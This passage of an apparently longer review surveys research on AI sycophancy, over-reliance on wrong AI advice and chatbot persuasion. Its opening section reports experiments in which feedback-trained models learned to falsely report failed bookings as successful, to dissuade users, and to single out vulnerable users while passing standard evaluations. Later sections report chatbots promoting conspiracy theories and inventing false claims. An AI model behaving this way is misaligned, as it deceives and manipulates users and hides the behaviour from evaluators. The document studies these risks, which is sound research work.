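Training a model on user approval can reward worse behaviour than agreement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a travel-booking tool failed in a way the user could not see, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to provide it. The main model had already had safety training, but these behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

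The team then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Such a problem would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often showed no change in the manipulative models.

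Safeguards only partly helped. Adding ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model began discouraging people from booking instead, which the filter detected less well.

These experiments show what can happen if users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would. The researchers describe the feedback in one scenario as unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough, which is reasonable given the 2% result. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harmful behaviour much more common than training over one or two, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Even if they are right, these results do not support the idea that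 planning ahead makes a chatbot more manipulative.

A later test used a simulated audience instead of individual users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated customers, voters and readers would prefer. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was in false claims in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The exception was the other model's posts, where false claims fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competing for approval therefore tended to make content less honest, but most messages remained free of the problem.

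### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to think that sycophancy fools only gullible people. But someone can weigh evidence correctly and still go wrong if they misjudge where it comes from. The standard rule for updating a belief, known as Bayes' rule, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

A user might suspect that a colleague is sabotaging them and put the odds at 1 to 1. They ask a chatbot, which agrees. The user assumes that a chatbot would be four times as likely to agree if the suspicion were true as if it were false, so the odds become 4 to 1. After two more confirmations, they are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of over 98%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, each confirmation should have multiplied the odds by one, leaving them at 1 to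 1.

A user who thinks a chatbot may be flattering them can correct for it. Suppose the user asks about a suspicion they hold, and the chatbot agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest opinion, which supports the suspicion 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. The chance of agreement is then 90% if the suspicion is true and 60% if it is false. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the suspicion is true by only 1.5, so three of them raise even odds to about 3.4 to 1. This calculation requires the user to know how often the chatbot flatters, and it assumes that the three replies are independent, which they may not be when they come from the same chatbot.

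Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this idea into a model of a whole conversation. "Delusional spiralling" refers to cases in which people become confident of outlandish beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. In the model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round:

1. The user voices one of the claims, more often the one they currently think likelier.
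2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence that bear on the question.
3. It either reports one of them at random or, when being sycophantic, gives whatever reply best supports what the user just said, true or not.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The last step creates a feedback loop. A user who leans slightly towards the false claim voices it more often, receives more support for it and leans further. The chatbot is designed only to support the user's latest remark. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, it happened to half of the simulated users.

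Making the chatbot truthful reduced users' false certainty but did not eliminate it, because a chatbot can support a false belief by selecting true facts. Warning users also helped. Warned users tried to work out both how sycophantic the chatbot was and whether the claim was true. They could detect very sycophantic chatbots, so the risk was greatest at moderate levels of sycophancy, where the replies still seemed informative. Among warned users, a truthful but selective chatbot caused more false certainty than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

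The results for warned users are the most striking, because the unwarned users reasoned carefully but started with a false belief about their source. Chandra and colleagues argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, we should expect ordinary people to be vulnerable too, but this does not follow in every case. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot is a worse reasoner than the simulated user but is safer from this error. The simulated users also had no other source of information, knew nothing about the subject at the start and talked to the chatbot for 100 rounds. The model gives strong reason to think that sycophancy can cause false certainty, but its percentages are not estimates for real users. The section "Experiments on influence that nobody intended" covers measured effects.

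### How well AI predicts individuals

Much of the concern about AI influence assumes that a system can predict how a particular person will react. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2025 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did. But these were laboratory tasks, and the model could use a participant's earlier choices in a task to predict the next one, so its success does not show that it could predict how someone would respond to advice about their marriage. Critics also object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind, since a program can predict choices without reaching them as people do.

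In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people at length, had a language model use each interview to answer surveys as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. They then divided the agreement rate by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair standard, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict people's answers more consistently than they repeat them, but it produces a higher figure than plain agreement. For example, if a person repeated 80 of 100 answers and the simulation matched 60, its score would be 75% rather than 60%. A long interview may also reveal some of the survey answers directly.

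Later studies of "digital twins", simulations of particular people built from data about them, have had weaker results. One difficulty is that a twin can be accurate without capturing anything individual about the person. If 80% of people agree with a statement, twins that always agree will be right for 80% of them, even though every twin gives the same answer. A better test is whether the twins differ from one another in the same ways as the people they simulate.

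Predicting what a group prefers is easier. El and Zou tested one of their trained models on real people, who chose its sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated customers had therefore taught the model something about what real people prefer, though the advantage was modest and participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

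Several of the mechanisms do not require precise predictions about individuals. The video app in the earlier example predicted the behaviour of a group. A sycophantic chatbot does not have to infer what the user believes, because the user has just said so. The models that Williams and colleagues trained identified vulnerable users from a few clues about their character. The difficulty of predicting individuals is a stronger reason to doubt that finely tailored persuasion works. The section "Experiments on changing opinions" covers whether personal data makes messages more persuasive.

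### Why the effects may be small

A persuasive message affects only the people who receive it. If a conversation with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by 3 points, and one voter in twenty had one, the average shift across all voters would be 0.15 points. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. If it is no more effective, AI mainly makes messages cheaper to write, which helps little when the expensive part is getting people's attention.

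Competing messages also offset one another. Suppose the user who reached odds of 64 to 1 then talks to a friend who disagrees, and thinks the friend's objection is four times more likely if the suspicion is false than if it is true. The odds drop to 16 to 1, and two more such objections bring them to even. In an election, both sides can use the same chatbots, and their efforts may largely cancel out.

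People are also hard to persuade when they already hold a firm view. A user who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach only 64 to 1,000, a probability of about 6%, after the same three confirmations. Chandra and colleagues likewise found less false certainty when their simulated users began closer to the truth. Many people will also not treat a chatbot's agreement as strong evidence.

These arguments are strongest for political campaigns, which have to reach strangers who have heard the other side. They are weaker for an assistant or companion that someone opens every day, because it already has the user's attention, no opponent is in the conversation, and people often bring it questions they are undecided about. Its influence then depends largely on whether small effects add up. A shift of 0.1 points per session would be too small for most single-session experiments to detect. Over 100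 sessions, the total would be 10 points if the shifts accumulated, but almost nothing if each faded before the next session.

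## Experiments on accepting wrong answers from AI

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's answer, and then answers again. Researchers sometimes make the AI's answer wrong on purpose. They use the participant's first answer to distinguish people who dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from people who would have been wrong anyway. Psychologists used this design with human advisers before they used it with chatbots.

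Two rates summarise the results:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

Some researchers count only the questions on which the participant initially disagreed with the AI, since someone who already had the same answer did not need the advice.

### Why a high rate can go with little harm

Suppose someone who would get 60 of 100 questions right alone gets help from an AI that is right on 80. They accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They reject the other 8 wrong answers and answer half of those questions correctly themselves. Their under-reliance rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%, and their over-reliance rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Yet they score 76 + 4 = 80, 20 more than they would have scored alone. They would also have scored 80 by accepting every answer, because they corrected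 four of the AI's wrong answers but replaced four of its right answers with wrong ones.

Now suppose a better AI errs on only 5 questions and the same person accepts 4 of those errors. The over-reliance rate has risen to 80%, but the harm has fallen by two-thirds:

accepted errors = questions × AI's error rate × over-reliance rate

first AI: 100 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 12

second AI: 100 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 4

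If all errors are equally harmful, the number of errors people accept is a better guide to harm than the share they accept. But the second AI does more harm overall if its errors are more than three times as harmful, for instance if the first AI misspells names and the second gets drug doses wrong, or if people ask it more than three times as many questions because it is better. The share matters most when an AI may get worse without warning, perhaps after an update or on an unfamiliar topic. If the second AI began to make 20 errors in 100 answers, a person who still accepted 80% of its errors would accept 16.

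Experiments with planted errors measure how often people accept an AI's wrong answers. They can't show how many errors people accept in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, and they usually set that rate high to get enough errors to study.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

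In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

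The second figure overstates the damage. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, and the chatbot's errors were the ones people tend to make by themselves. Accuracy gives a fairer picture:

| Share of puzzles solved | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
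| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, having a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by an average of 14.3 points, counting people who never opened it. If wrong advice affected accuracy only when people asked for it, which they did on 52.8% of these puzzles, it lowered their accuracy in those cases by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but much smaller than one might infer from the 79.8% figure. Across right and wrong advice together, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

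The AI also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for people working alone, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call the overall pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their results show that people adopted the answers, but they did not observe how much thought people gave them first. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed 72.3% of it with the limit and 74.6% without.

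Puzzles like these require an answer, whereas in ordinary life people can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that allowed this response. People with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

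Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new health assistant, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Each participant sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible. The main outcome was a rating after a single exchange, so the experiment measured trust rather than over-reliance.

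### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested whether expertise helps people spot AI mistakes. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult a version with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

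Doctors given the error-free version scored 84.9% and those given the faulty version scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

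The trial shows how much worse the doctors did with faulty AI advice than with good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it does not show whether those given faulty advice would have done better alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong AI advice than with none.

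An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues allows a comparison of radiologists with different levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
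|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they answered wrongly in most of these cases. The groups hardly differed when the suggestions were right. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on routine cases with an accurate AI would therefore miss most of this difference.

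Behaviour may differ in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. The result is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not detect a doctor accepting the chatbot's view if most doctors would have reached the same view anyway. It also cannot show what doctors would do with a seriously wrong recommendation.

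### When people reject good advice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often people reviewing AI output accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. The researchers asked 2,784 paid online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. They scored the workers on the last seven of ten tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one.

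How well people caught mistakes depended mainly on the type of mistake. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of mistakes they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct suggestion for one company, which only 21% of participants accepted, because confirming it required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. These workers accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones when they could not check them, so it would be wrong to call them too trusting or too sceptical in general.

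Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The sceptics were more accurate partly because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics could easily have scored lower than the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

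A trial from 2024 is often cited as evidence of under-reliance among doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American doctors worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half of the doctors could also use a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model therefore gained little of this advantage. They may have rejected good advice, but they may also have asked the model poor questions or seldom consulted it.

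Such results were common at the time. Also in 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments predate current models, but a more accurate AI is harder for a person to improve on. In 100 answers, a person has 20 errors to find if the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 5 if it is right 95% of the time. In the second case, someone who rejects 5% of the AI's right answers loses almost as many correct answers as they could gain by fixing every error.

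### Track records, feedback and rewards

People could avoid both errors by learning how reliable a system is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

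On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Students whose chatbot had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% in the mixed group and 61% for those whose chatbot had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues chose a question on which each student had little confidence, so some would have switched by chance. They estimate this chance rate as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2. For a student who was 20% confident, that is 40%, which was also the average. Since 61% is above that rate, even a chatbot that had always been wrong had some influence. Across all the groups, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

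The students learned only when they were told the answers. Across the series, Jones and colleagues report that people given feedback followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave no advantage. The lack of feedback may also explain a result from Beck and colleagues, whose participants never learned which suggestions had been wrong. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to how participants treated the rest.

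Outside experiments, people often get feedback late or not at all. Someone who follows bad career advice may never find out that it was bad. Students in the first experiment also struggled to say why a chatbot had been wrong. The unhelpful chatbot had been instructed to mislead them, but the students who used it thought honest mistakes were about equally likely. The difference matters because a chatbot that makes honest mistakes may make them only on hard questions, whereas one instructed to mislead can be wrong on easy ones too.

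Rewarding accuracy has had mixed results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that people relied on AI less and overrode it more often when they were rewarded for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no meaningful change, perhaps because the bonus was small (£0.75) and most people could not expect to win it. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents per correct answer, entry into a lottery and immediate feedback. Together, these more than doubled the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode, from 20.0% to 42.3%.

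That success looks more modest in the table of results, because people with rewards and feedback also did much better alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with about 12 points for people without rewards or feedback. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the unaided figures are imprecise and the difference between 19 and 12 may be due to chance. But there is no sign that wrong advice lowered the motivated group's scores any less, even though trying harder raised their accuracy in every condition.

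### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations can increase over-reliance, as the earlier example of explainable AI showed. A 2024 experiment tested this with news headlines and trivia (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*). Some participants saw only a verdict that a statement was true or false, while others also saw a reason. The deceptive explanations could strengthen belief in misinformation. However, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that explanations often make little difference to over-reliance.

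Whether an explanation makes people more or less likely to accept a wrong answer may depend on its format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. This may be because readers can find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, while a list gives them little to check.

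Telling people how confident the AI is carries a similar risk, because they may adopt its confidence as their own. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was no longer involved, and feedback only partly reduced it. Stated confidence therefore helps only if it is accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are still difficult to compute for language models.

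*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two kinds of cue. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

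This is among the better results for any remedy, since it comes from a randomised trial with professionals and measures the quality of their work. The trial does not separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately and other models may spot such errors easily. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and the light would then be green when it should be red.

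### Forced reflection, verification and warnings

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first or wait to see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and Huang and colleagues report that they can reduce over-reliance. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, every student answered before talking to the chatbot, and many still switched to a false answer.

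It also matters which choice the extra effort falls on. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This made rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it, and these workers accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent. A company that looked only at over-reliance would drop the requirement, even though accuracy gives it little reason to keep or drop it. Where missing an error is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, making suggestions harder to reject is still a bad idea.

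Liao and Sundar tested warnings and verification tools in an experiment on health claims. Participants saw a small icon warning that information might be incorrect, a button they had to click to check the answer before continuing, an optional button, or none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button is a better test of whether checking lowers trust, but McVerry's article does not give its effect separately.

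Other experiments suggest that people often accept wrong answers even after a general warning. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. Both groups still followed a good deal of wrong advice, although neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people tell which answer to doubt. The traffic light and the feedback that helped students discount an unreliable chatbot did help people tell.

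### Supervising agents

All of these experiments asked people to judge individual answers, and none tested people supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running software or making purchases. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a small amount of relevant research, in which adding pauses or dividing the steps between person and agent changed how much people relied on the agent. The section "Conversation logs and platform data" covers how often users let agents act unchecked.

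The rates from advice experiments may not carry over to long tasks, because errors in a long task can build on one another. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of a serious error at each. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A supervisor with an over-reliance rate of 60%, as in the first worked example, would catch 40% of the errors, leaving about a 26% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes that the supervisor checks the fiftieth step as carefully as the first, which is doubtful. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so catching the error afterwards is not enough. An experiment could plant an error at a known step and record whether the supervisor stops the agent before that step takes effect.

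## Experiments on changing opinions

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, chat with an AI instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. Researchers need this group because ratings can change without any persuasion. For example, someone who gave an unusually extreme first answer will often give a milder one ten minutes later. Researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, usually after adjusting for the first ones.

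Comparing the results with those of a neutral chat does not rule out politeness as an explanation. People who have heard one side for ten minutes can guess which answer the experimenters want, and some may give it without having changed their minds. Asking them again weeks later is a partial check, since few people would keep up a polite answer for that long.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

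Much of the current work builds on two experiments from 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe it and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut each description over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. Many psychologists had thought that facts would do little to shift such beliefs, because the beliefs satisfy needs such as a wish for certainty.

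Belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who had discussed their theory with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was only about 6 points among people who rated the theory as extremely important to them. Two months later, the researchers found no significant fading. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their old belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

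In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human, so the AI's authority does not seem to explain the result.

Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut in one respect, because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with a neutral chat, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot argued less from evidence and more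 often advised people to wait for it. The effect was about the same after Kirk's death, when more information was available, so a shortage of facts may not be why both effects were smaller than in the 2024 study.

The later effects of these conversations were mixed. After a second apparent attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about that attempt would stay hidden. But about a month after the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no detectable difference in conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan.

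### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method can spread false beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

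Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour moved 7% that far. Participants still rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not, and often argued against it instead. When it complied, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts, much as the truthful but selective chatbot did in the simulations described earlier.

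The fourth experiment compared newer models. The researchers gave them permission to invent evidence but left their safeguards in place:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this use. The Claude model made about half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini but was no less persuasive, which is further evidence that a chatbot can mislead someone without lying constantly.

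The two official reviews disagree about whether AI instils true and false beliefs equally well. In these experiments it did on average, when the model complied. But the participants had picked theories they were undecided about, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic. They also cannot show how long a false belief would last, because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level.

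### Voters

In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2024 US election, the chatbots had more effect on opponents of the candidate they promoted than on supporters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

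The effects were larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report a similarly large effect for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that most Americans had settled views of Trump and Harris, while fewer people had thought much about the ballot measure.

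Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-leaning candidates. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about the candidates' personalities. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

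In the largest study in the field, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To find out which features matter most, they varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. They then measured how much each change added to the conversation's effect on participants' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

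| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
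| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power (3.19 points). A forecast of persuasiveness based on size alone could therefore be badly wrong.

The team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Developers use predicted user ratings in a similar way to train chatbots, but here the goal was to change opinions instead of satisfying users. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with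 the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify a small open model, so safeguards in the largest commercial models would not stop someone from doing the same.

The team also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction. These included moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

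Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results by information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change the tone and length of the replies. The Lin experiment supports the explanation more directly, because removing the facts made the chatbot less persuasive.

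When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to Waldron, David Rand, an author of both this study and the voter experiment, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

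Combining the most effective features gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

### AI against skilled persuaders

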